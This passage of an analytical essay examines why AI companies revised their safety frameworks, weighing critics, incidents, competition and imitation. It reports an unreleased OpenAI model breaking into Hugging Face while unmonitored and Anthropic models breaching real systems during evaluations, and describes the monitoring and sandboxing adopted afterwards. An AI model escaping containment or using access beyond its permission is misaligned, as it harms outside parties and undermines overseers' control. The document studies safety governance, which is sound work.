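| Staff finished the latest tests three days after the three-month limit | Defined the interval more clearly and extended it to six months |
| Staff replaced the placeholder autonomy tests named in the policy without revising the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether this was allowed |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Began to track such gaps |
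| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the required safety margin | Replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement |

The missing techniques included best-of-N and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). Testing a model without them may underestimate its capabilities.

These details are good evidence of internal learning because outsiders could hardly have known them. Anthropic had recorded the missing techniques in an internal report. A critic could have complained that weak testing makes models look safe, but could not have told Anthropic which of its tests had the problem. Anthropic mentions no outside complaint in the review. Someone who argued before October 2024 that three months was too short for thorough testing might still have contributed, but showing this would require evidence that the argument added something to what staff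 had learned by missing the deadline.

The review explains why Anthropic reconsidered the interval better than it explains why Anthropic chose six months. The three-day overrun was about 3% of the interval, and a two-week grace period would have covered it, but Anthropic doubled the interval. Anthropic said that the delay had produced better tests and that it wanted to avoid rushed ones, which is a reason for a longer interval but not for six months in particular.

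Anthropic also published the review together with the new policy, so it had already chosen its changes when it described the problems. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it should track its compliance better. A critic could have concluded from the same missed deadline that the company needed stricter enforcement. The shortfalls are therefore better evidence of what prompted the revision than of why Anthropic chose these changes.

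### Two thresholds revised in 2026

Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in RSP 3.3 and its threshold for automated research in RSP 3.4. It does not cite a test result for either change in its changelog, though testing is an obvious possible cause. Anthropic says it revised the weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". It says the research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" and that further issues had come up in discussion.

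Some indirect evidence suggests that testing contributed to the second change. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older, lower threshold for automated research. It added that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic then defined its new research threshold three times in five months, in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4. We would expect roughly this pattern if the people assessing the models kept finding the definitions hard to apply.

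Under version 3.4, a model can cross the threshold by accelerating AI progress, but only if the pace is double each of two baselines. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and the other is the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In spring 2026, the outside reviewer METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. METR was criticising a risk report, not the RSP. The RSP's research threshold had covered faster AI progress since version 3.0 in February, so the review came too late to prompt Anthropic to include acceleration.

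The review came before version 3.4 and may have been part of the discussion that Anthropic mentions. But in that version Anthropic excluded steady progress, however much AI contributes to it, which does little to address METR's concern and may even go against it. If METR influenced this revision, it more likely helped keep the issue under discussion than suggested the change Anthropic made.

### OpenAI's rewrite after the Hugging Face break-in

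During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to the break-in and to OpenAI's finding that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity.

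Astra was a different model from the one that escaped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion about Astra through its own evaluations and said Astra was not involved in the break-in. A model at the Critical level could find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human help. OpenAI therefore had an internal finding, as well as an incident, as a reason for the rewrite.

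One of the new measures is closely connected to the break-in. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The system samples every token (a short piece of text) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that it adds about 20% to the computing cost.

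The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of this model during testing seems to have become public only after the break-in. Before then, only a critic who already knew about the gap could have asked OpenAI to close it, though an outsider might have asked OpenAI to monitor all its models during testing.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI as saying that its new measures were part of a wider tightening as its models became more capable, not solely a response to the break-in. The article paraphrases OpenAI rather than quoting it. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* gives a similar account, but adds that the incident made OpenAI realise its safety assumptions had been too weak.

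By saying "not solely", OpenAI concedes that the break-in played some part. OpenAI also has an interest in presenting the changes as part of a plan, because that makes it look prepared. However, the finding about Astra gives the statement some independent support.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. That August, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security standards. It may simply have been applying the existing framework, which would explain the pause without the break-in or a critic.

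### What critics had asked for, and what OpenAI published

Critics had asked for several changes after OpenAI issued the April 2025 version. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune the next day, included some of their objections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that companies used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations. Others thought OpenAI should have kept persuasion among the risks the framework covers. That August, METR asked for the criteria OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is "High" risk.

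None of these requests closely matches what OpenAI announced in August 2026. The nearest match is the argument, made by risk management researchers since at least early 2025, that developers should do more risk management before the final training run. OpenAI said in August that it was building in safeguards earlier in development. But the researchers were addressing the whole industry, not objecting to a clause in OpenAI's framework.

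OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework but had apparently not published it by the start of December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, classed Astra as Critical and still linked to the April 2025 framework. Until a new version is published, the available evidence concerns OpenAI's practices, and nobody can show that the break-in or a critique changed the framework's wording.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives the fullest description of those practices. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It says that after the incident it rebuilt its research systems around sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do), virtual machines and barriers that cut whole clusters of computers off from the internet. It also tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape.

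OpenAI adds that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and says it now monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools. Naming the cause alongside the change is as good evidence as citing a critic by name would be. The evidence is weaker for the use of safety cases, another new process mentioned in the post, because OpenAI does not say where it got that idea or tie it to a particular failure.

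### When an incident proves a critic right

Suppose a researcher had warned OpenAI in the spring that one of its models might escape during testing. The model's break-in at another company would have proved the researcher right, and OpenAI's later repairs might have matched the warning closely. But OpenAI would have had to repair its containment after the break-in whether or not anyone had predicted it. The researcher would deserve credit for the prediction, but would need other evidence to show that the warning led to the repairs.

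The most useful evidence is what the company did between the warning and the incident. If staff started work on better containment in May, the warning may have prompted them. If they did nothing until July and then worked on little else, the incident was probably the reason.

Pachocki's explanation suggests that no such warning had persuaded the people in charge, since they would presumably have monitored the model if they had accepted that it might break out. The explanation is embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes it somewhat more believable, but admitting an underestimate is less damaging than admitting that the company ignored a warning.

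An incident can still help a critic indirectly. Staff who had dismissed the researcher in the spring might take the researcher's other recommendations more seriously in August. An investigator would look for changes that the researcher had requested but the incident did not make necessary.

One company's incident can also affect its competitors. The Free Press Journal reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. If both companies then tightened their test environments, the break-in and the searches of past tests that followed it would be a simpler explanation than one company copying the other or the same critic persuading both.

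### Clauses about what competitors do

Competition is harder to test as a rival explanation because it rarely produces a single dated event. Some frameworks do have clauses about it, which let the company adjust its own safeguards based on what other developers do.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

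Anthropic had a similar idea earlier. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the RSP had always included language about revising key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this approach with an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table uses the appendix's wording from version 3.4.

| | Anthropic before 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic since February 2026 |
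|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The company requires its own safeguards | The company requires its own safeguards | The strictest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |
| Conduct by rivals that matters | They do not keep similar commitments | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | None will soon have a comparable model, or all can argue strongly that theirs are safe |
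| Result | Anthropic might revise its commitments | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Anthropic will delay its own models if necessary |

Anthropic promises that if it is in the lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises that if competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them.

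The two companies' policies differ mainly in what happens when nobody knows enough about the competitors. Under its April 2025 clause, OpenAI has to confirm that the situation has changed before it can relax a safeguard, so it has reason to keep the safeguard when it is unsure. Anthropic is bound only if it has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its competitors' safety, and without that evidence it is free to continue. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either scenario applies.

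As an internal check, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report if the company's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create similar risks.

### Competition, imitation or a shared argument

Two companies that adopt such clauses within a year of each other may be responding to competition, or one may have copied the other. They may also have accepted the same argument independently.

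If a particular competitor's move had caused either revision, we would expect a release dated shortly before the revision, and perhaps a reference to that release. OpenAI's clause is hypothetical and names no rival. Anthropic's RSP describes a developer that pauses while others race ahead with weak protections, and says that "this situation has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for. That is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic was not reacting to one competitor's failure to protect its models. The passage fits a fear of future competition much better, as does the remark by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan about competitors "blazing ahead".

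Anthropic may have imitated OpenAI, which published its clause ten months before RSP 3.0. But Anthropic's policies had included the general idea before OpenAI published its clause, and the 2026 appendix reverses that clause's structure. OpenAI could as easily have borrowed from Anthropic. Anthropic may also have noticed that OpenAI kept its clause despite criticism, and concluded that it could withstand similar criticism itself. There is no public evidence for this, although a company would naturally notice such a thing.

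If the clauses came from a shared argument, their reasoning should be similar but worded differently, and it should predate them. The evidence fits this explanation best. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. OpenAI's condition about overall risk relies on the related idea that another risky model may matter less when a rival has already released one. Karnofsky had suggested something similar in a report he wrote before he had a revision to defend.

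But the argument that a company acting alone will fall behind can lead it either to make a looser promise or to ask for rules that bind everyone. In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for common safety standards so that careful developers would not be at a disadvantage. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they noted that OpenAI's own pause in September had weakened its competitive position. The argument also doesn't explain why a company acted when it did. The shared argument probably explains most of the clauses' content, while the growing prospect of competition helps explain why companies wanted them by 2025 and 2026.

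### When companies copy stricter practices

Companies can also imitate each other's stricter practices. Anthropic claims that its RSP encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. OpenAI's first version appeared three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind's appeared eight months after Anthropic's. These dates are consistent with Anthropic's claim, but they are equally consistent with all three companies having listened to the same outside researchers.

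In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how such imitation might work. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media can have a similar effect.

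Competition for recruits would leave evidence that a critique would not, such as recruiters' notes about why candidates declined an offer, but none of it is public. Amodei knows what he tells candidates, but he can only infer why other companies changed their minds, and his account makes his own company look good. The mechanism he describes is plausible, but his account is weak evidence about any particular revision.

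Anthropic has promised one kind of imitation in writing, so the evidence for it is firmer. Under the RSP appendix, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model. A critic who persuades OpenAI to adopt such a safeguard could therefore affect Anthropic without contacting it.

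Similar documents can also have a common cause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties, five months after Anthropic did. OpenAI may have copied the arrangement, but both companies were preparing for the same laws.

### Changes that the critics opposed

Most of the public critics disliked the clauses about competitors. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said of OpenAI's update that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". He thought competitive pressure governed its decisions. OpenAI's clause is consistent with his view, but also with a sincere belief that a company achieves little by holding back alone.

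A change that goes against the critics' wishes is good evidence that they did not persuade the company to make it. If competition or internal research was strong enough to produce that change, it was probably also strong enough to produce some of the changes the critics liked. For example, some experts praised the clearer risk categories in OpenAI's April 2025 update. An investigator who attributes those categories to outside advice and the update's unpopular clause to commercial pressure needs separate evidence for each.

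Critics may still have limited a change they failed to stop. OpenAI thanked external researchers for contributing to the update. One of them might have objected to a broader clause in a draft and persuaded OpenAI to add the four conditions. The promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly is the sort of thing a critic would ask for, but OpenAI's own staff could also have thought of it. Only a draft or a witness could show which happened.

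### When an incident and a critique act together

A company may ignore a good proposal for years and adopt it a month after something goes wrong. The incident then prompts the company to use a remedy that the critique supplied. In Mackie's terms, the incident is one of the other conditions the critique needed to have an effect.

Some invented numbers show how this affects credit. The table gives the chance that a company adopts a particular safeguard within a year.

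| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 5% | 30% |
| Critique | 10% | 70% |

Suppose the critique and the incident both happen, and the company adopts the safeguard. The chance of adoption was 70%. It would have been 30% without the critique, 10% without the incident and 5% without either. So the critique added 40 percentage points and the incident added 60, but together they added only 65. The separate effects add up to 100 because most of the critique's effect depended on the incident, and much of the incident's effect depended on the critique. It would therefore be a mistake to ask what percentage of the credit belongs to each.

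The same numbers show why a critique can seem to fail for a long time. Before the incident, it raised the chance of adoption by only five percentage points. A funder who judged the critic then would have seen almost no effect, although the company already had a proposal it could use later.

A critique followed by an incident and a change is not enough to support this explanation. The critic must have proposed the remedy before the incident, and someone at the company must have known about the proposal or learned of it afterwards. The remedy should also be one that the incident did not make obvious. For example, staff could think of monitoring on their own after an unmonitored model escapes.

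OpenAI's use of safety cases is a better candidate for a change influenced by an outside critique. The break-in created a need for stronger containment, but OpenAI could have met that need without adopting this way of arguing that a model is safe. Anthropic had drawn on the method in 2024, and Google DeepMind's framework referred to safety cases in early 2025. The incident probably prompted OpenAI to use an existing idea, which it could have taken from a competitor, a critic or its own staff.

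The rewritten Preparedness Framework could provide a clearer test. If OpenAI publishes its criteria for "High" capability there, METR could cite its August 2025 request for them, which OpenAI answered without publishing them. The break-in did not obviously call for those criteria, so the incident alone would not explain well why OpenAI published them. If the framework restores safety tests for fine-tuned models, Adler would have a similar claim.

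## Claims of credit and the critiques that changed nothing

METR and Adler would each gain by claiming credit for such changes, whether or not they had caused them. A critic who can point to a changed clause finds it easier to raise money and to get the next meeting with a developer. Developers also gain, since they look responsive when they say they listened to critics and look like leaders when they say rivals followed their example.

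These incentives can also lead people to understate a critique's influence. A campaigner who wants a new law may prefer to say that companies ignore criticism, because that supports making the rules compulsory. A reviewer with private access may keep quiet about a success to protect their relationship with the company. A company may avoid crediting a critic because this would concede that the old text was faulty. It would therefore be wrong to discount every claim by the same amount.

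The more consistent problem is that critics and companies tend to publicise the requests that succeeded, and few keep a public list of those that changed nothing. One exception is the gpt-oss review, after which OpenAI published its refusals.

### Anthropic's claim to have led other companies

When Anthropic released RSP 3.0 in February 2026, it assessed what the policy had achieved since 2023. One of the policy's aims had been a "race to the top", in which companies would have reasons to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic counted this as a success, saying that the RSP "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months".

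The order of publication fits the claim, although Google DeepMind took eight months. But Anthropic's own earlier policy, RSP 2.0, contains two rival explanations. Anthropic wrote there that it had designed the policy "in the spirit of" a framework METR had introduced and of emerging government proposals. It added that the policy helped satisfy the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, two months before the first RSP.

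OpenAI and Google DeepMind could also have taken the idea from METR or responded to governments. Anthropic may still have contributed by showing that a company could adopt such a policy and stay in business. That is a smaller achievement than readers of the 2026 post might imagine, and METR would deserve part of the credit for it. Better evidence would be a statement from someone at OpenAI or Google DeepMind that the RSP had put a framework on the agenda, or a draft showing when work on one began, but Anthropic offered neither.

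Anthropic listed failures in the same post, but they were also its reasons for loosening the policy. Admitting them therefore adds less credibility to its self-assessment than admitting failures usually would.

The claim also leaves out that, although other companies followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, Anthropic was still not confident that they would stop when it did. thezvi summarises one argument for the new policy as "No one followed", although in the same post he repeats Anthropic's claim that it got OpenAI and DeepMind to develop frameworks. Both statements can be true, because "No one followed" is about commitments rather than documents. His repetition of Anthropic's claim adds almost no evidence for it, since he was going through the company's own assessment.

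Amodei's account of how recruits lead rivals to adopt Anthropic's practices also has a weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may cite a practice to seem like a good cultural fit. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. Anthropic would still have influenced them, but that influence could fade as the misunderstanding cleared up.

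Anthropic's RSP plausibly contributed to OpenAI's framework, and perhaps to Google DeepMind's. There is no public evidence that either company would have had no framework without it.

### A rating group's claim

SaferAI makes a more cautious claim in its December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues write there that public assessment "may incentivize improvement through reputational effects" and that developers often respond to public evaluation. The passage is about ratings in general and does not credit SaferAI with any particular revision.

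Anthropic had the highest rating, 34%, and Cohere had the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks within five months. By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind strengthened more of its existing commitments than it weakened, removed or relocated, while Anthropic did the opposite. Only Google DeepMind's result fits SaferAI's claim. Neither result is strong evidence, because Anthropic's rewrite was already well under way when the ratings appeared.

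A single criterion gives a clearer test. SaferAI asks companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm, and every company scored below 25% on this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), published seven months later, still recommends "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, and gives no probability. The rating had no visible effect on this point. Anthropic may have felt little pressure, since a company can rank first with a score of 34%.

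SaferAI could claim many successes if it wanted to. Stelling and colleagues suggest improvements for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. If companies would have made 5% of these improvements anyway, SaferAI could point to 39 changes that matched its advice without having caused any of them. Even a critic who makes only 20 independent requests, each with a 20% chance of being met regardless, has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of seeing at least one met.

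### What happened to SaferAI's objections

To judge how a critic fared overall, an investigator has to start with everything the critic asked for. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos criticised RSP 2.0 soon after Anthropic published it in October 2024. He objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with vague descriptions. In version 1.0, a model crossed the autonomy threshold if it succeeded at 50% of a list of tasks. Version 2.0 replaced that test with whether the model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

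Papadatos also objected that Anthropic now described the aims of its safeguards instead of specific measures, and that the company was asking outsiders to trust it. He warned that more leeway over the thresholds could lead Anthropic to put scaling ahead of safety, especially as competition increased.

He somewhat overstated how precise version 1.0 was. Anthropic calls the tasks in that version placeholders on its updates page, and a forum reader who compared the two versions noted that another passage treated them as illustrations. But other people shared his concern. A contributor to the online discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that employees would now design tests "on the fly" and send the results to a chief executive with a huge incentive to deploy the model.

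The table follows six of SaferAI's objections to version 3.4. "Partly met" means that Anthropic moved towards the request but left out an important part of it. "Overtaken" means that Anthropic removed the commitment that made the objection matter.

| Objection in October 2024 | RSP 3.4, July 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The research threshold is hard to measure | Progress must double against two baselines, or models must be able to replace all research staff at up to five times the cost | Partly met |
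| Anthropic no longer fixes its tests in advance | Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific advance detail | Unmet |
| ASL-3 safeguards are described only by their aims | Anthropic names the kinds of protection it will maintain or improve | Partly met |
| The same is true of safeguards for more capable models | Anthropic rejects lists of controls as "overly rigid" | Unmet |
| Outsiders have to trust the company | Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, with outside review of some | Partly met |
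| The company has too much leeway to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold | Crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to pause regardless of competitors | Overtaken |

Anthropic fully met none of the objections, and there is another good explanation for each of the three that it partly met.

The first revision after the criticism was version 2.1, in March 2025. Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels and gave more detail about the safeguards each would require. This was a step towards what SaferAI wanted, but Anthropic had already promised in version 2.0 to specify those safeguards more precisely. The current definition of the threshold came more than a year later, after readers had questioned a different wording.

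The ASL-3 safeguards have a similar history. On the day it released version 2.0, Anthropic also published a description of its plans for them, with four layers of protection against misuse and 17 security measures. It called this description non-binding, so SaferAI could reasonably object that it was no substitute for a commitment. By July 2026, Anthropic had used ASL-3 protections for more than a year. It could name them in the policy because it had built them, and it still says the specifics may change.

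The outside checks are a real change, but they came long after SaferAI's criticism, and many people had asked for similar checks. The checks are also limited. Review is required only if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the risk assessment is adequate.

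Anthropic has also adopted some measurable goals of the kind SaferAI wanted, but not as firm commitments. One was to find at least as many ways around its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports that it completed this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. A reader can check the goal against its deadline, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it was met.

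Anthropic considered and rejected the alternative on the two unmet objections, but it concedes part of SaferAI's case. In version 3.4, it says that relying on arguments instead of fixed requirements "creates a challenge", because people may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment.

Papadatos's warning about competition proved fairly accurate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Nine months later, Anthropic gave up that commitment in its old form, citing what other developers might do. His accurate warning does not mean that he influenced the change, and he was arguing for the opposite.

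An Anthropic employee who had been involved in the version 2.0 update answered several objections to it in the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Staff may therefore have seen SaferAI's critique as well, but there is no public sign that it affected a later version.

SaferAI could still truthfully tell its donors that Anthropic has since put numbers in its research threshold, named its safeguards and introduced outside review. A donor who read only this would not know that three other objections had failed, or that Anthropic had its own reasons for the changes.

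### How often a critique was necessary

One critic's record can't show how often a company would have changed the same commitments without criticism. To estimate that, an investigator needs a comparison group, such as similar commitments in Zhu's collection that nobody had criticised. Let p1 be the share of criticised commitments that companies changed in the way the critics wanted, and p0 the share of comparable uncriticised ones that they changed in the same direction. For a criticised commitment that changed, the probability that the critique was necessary is

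(p1 − p0) ÷ p1

Suppose companies changed 30% of the criticised commitments and 20% of the others. Out of 100 criticised commitments, they changed 30, but they would have changed 20 of those anyway. The critiques were therefore necessary for 10 of the 30 changes, or one third.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed that this formula is valid under two conditions. First, the two groups must be comparable, meaning that companies would also have changed 20% of the criticised commitments if nobody had criticised them. Second, critiques must never prevent a change that a critic wanted. Suppose that criticism made managers defensive and stopped them from improving five of the 100 criticised commitments. Then only 15 of the 30 changes would have happened without criticism, so the critiques were necessary for half of them. If the groups are comparable but some critiques prevent changes, the formula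 gives the minimum share of changes for which critiques were necessary.

Criticism of one commitment must not affect the others either. A company that reads a complaint about one vague deadline may fix every vague deadline in the document. The extra fixes raise p0 and make the critique look less important than it was.

Even if all of this holds, the result is only an average and can't be used to identify which ten of the 30 changes depended on criticism. An investigator could still use it as a starting probability before looking at the evidence for one case. It also covers only but-for causes, so it misses critiques that merely contributed. A randomly chosen change is more likely than not to have depended on criticism only if companies change criticised commitments at more than twice the rate of the others.

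### Why critics' choices distort the comparison

Critics look for weak clauses, which a company's staff may already plan to fix. Suppose companies change 30% of weak clauses and 10% of sound ones, whether or not anyone criticizes them. If critics criticize only weak clauses, p1 is 30%. If half the remaining clauses are weak, p0 is 20%. The formula again gives one third, although the true answer is zero.

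The bias can also go the other way if critics concentrate on weaknesses that a company wants to keep, such as its freedom to decide when a threshold applies. Suppose the company would have changed only 10% of these clauses without criticism, and changes 30% with it. The critiques were then necessary for two thirds of the changes. But if the company changes 20% of ordinary clauses, using them as the comparison would put that share at one third.

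One remedy is to compare weak clauses that critics attacked with weak clauses they didn't. People who don't know which clauses were attacked could rate how weak each clause in the old version was. This would help with the first problem more than the second, since outsiders can see that a clause is vague but may not know how much the company wants to keep it vague.

### What happened when an agency rated polluters

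The best-known attempt to measure a similar effect is *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), in which Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American firms and their environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised investors. KLD had greatly expanded the number of firms it rated, which created a natural experiment: Chatterji and Toffel could compare firms that had just received a poor rating with firms that had received a better one or none. They measured the firms' response by their toxic emissions, as reported to the US government.

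The firms with poor ratings later improved more than the others. Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain, such as those in heavily regulated industries, and their results broadly supported this.

The design deals with part of the selection problem. KLD did not add firms because their managers were about to clean up, whereas an AI critic may well choose a clause because it looks ready to change. But firms with poor ratings may have differed from the rest. A firm that has had an unusually bad year tends to look better afterwards even if nobody rates it, which is one reason to compare poorly rated firms with unrated firms that had similar emissions.

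The study makes it more plausible that SaferAI's ratings could affect developers, but its results don't transfer directly. SaferAI rated all twelve companies that had published frameworks, so there is no unrated group for comparison. Emissions also measure what a firm does, whereas a company can raise its framework score by adding a sentence, so a better score would not show that the company had become safer.

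Sample size is another difficulty. An investigator would need nearly 300 independent commitments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20%. Zhu's whole collection has 710 commitment instances, but many of them changed in the same few rewrites, so they are far from independent, and one decision at Anthropic could determine the result.

The finding about cheap improvements probably does carry over. If companies mostly make cheap changes, a critic can achieve a high success rate by asking for small things. A funder who compares critics by the share of their requests that companies adopt would then reward the least ambitious critics.

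### Three ways to measure lobbying

Researchers who study lobbyists have long had the same problem proving influence. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), Andreas Dür compares three approaches and recommends combining them, because each has different weaknesses.

| Approach | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process tracing | Follows the steps from a group's demand to a decision | Needs evidence about private decisions, and covers only a few cases |
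| Reputation (Dür calls it attributed influence) | Asks groups or observers who had influence | Measures what people believe, or want others to believe |
| Preferences attained | Compares what each group wanted with the outcome | Cannot by itself separate influence from luck |

The table of SaferAI's objections is a simple measure of preferences attained. If we count each partly met request as half, SaferAI got 1.5 of its six requests, or 25%. Someone who had asked Anthropic in October 2024 for a more flexible policy would have scored much higher, even if nobody at the company had read the request. SaferAI's low score doesn't prove that it had no influence either, since Anthropic might have loosened the policy further without its critics.

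This method also depends on knowing what each critic really wanted. A campaigner who expects to get half of what they ask for may ask for twice what they want, and will then look less successful than a critic who wanted the same result and asked only for that.

Surveying people about who had influence could reveal private contacts that leave no trace in the text. But thezvi's repetition of Anthropic's claim shows how a claimant's own account can build its reputation. In a field with so few developers, the people who could answer a survey read the same posts and often know each other. A researcher would do better to interview them separately, and to ask which specific events they saw before asking who was influential.

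Process tracing is the most practical of the three methods because there are only a handful of developers, so an investigator can study every important revision in detail. Measuring preferences attained is still a useful check, because the investigator has to list the failures and may find cases in which a critic got what they wanted without anyone noticing.

### Recording predictions before a revision

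Critics could make their later claims of credit easier to test by writing down what they expect before the next version appears. A useful record would include the text of the existing clause, the change the critic wants, what would count as partial success, a deadline, and the other reasons the company might have for making the change.

The critic should then give two probabilities that the change will happen by the deadline, one if they publish the critique and one if they stay silent. A single forecast isn't enough, because a critic may correctly predict a revision without affecting it.

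Suppose a critic plans to ask Anthropic for a lower threshold for automated research. In version 3.4, Anthropic already says that "it may be sensible" to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, so the critic might estimate a 30% chance of the change without the critique and a 40% chance with it. If Anthropic later adds the threshold, the probability that the critique was necessary is, by the critic's own estimates, (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4, or 25%. A critic who had written down these estimates beforehand would find it hard to claim full credit.

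Critics may choose numbers that make them look good, so it would be better to get the first probability from forecasters who have no stake in the answer and don't know a critique is coming. Other forecasters could read the critique and estimate the second probability.

A record needs a reliable date. For a public critique, an archived web page is enough. A reviewer who works in confidence could publish a cryptographic hash of the critique, a short code computed from the file that reveals nothing useful about a long document. If the company later lets the reviewer release the file, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published.

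Critics could also run a small experiment. A group might list 20 weak clauses, choose ten by lottery to criticise now, and withhold its objections to the other ten until after the next revision. The lottery would prevent critics' preference for certain kinds of clause from biasing the comparison. Ten clauses in each group would be far too few for a firm result, but several organisations could follow the same rules and pool their data. They would still have to watch for companies that respond to one objection by fixing similar clauses elsewhere.

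Urgent objections should stay out of the lottery. A critic who believes that a clause could let a dangerous model through should tell the company immediately, even if this makes the effect of the warning harder to measure.
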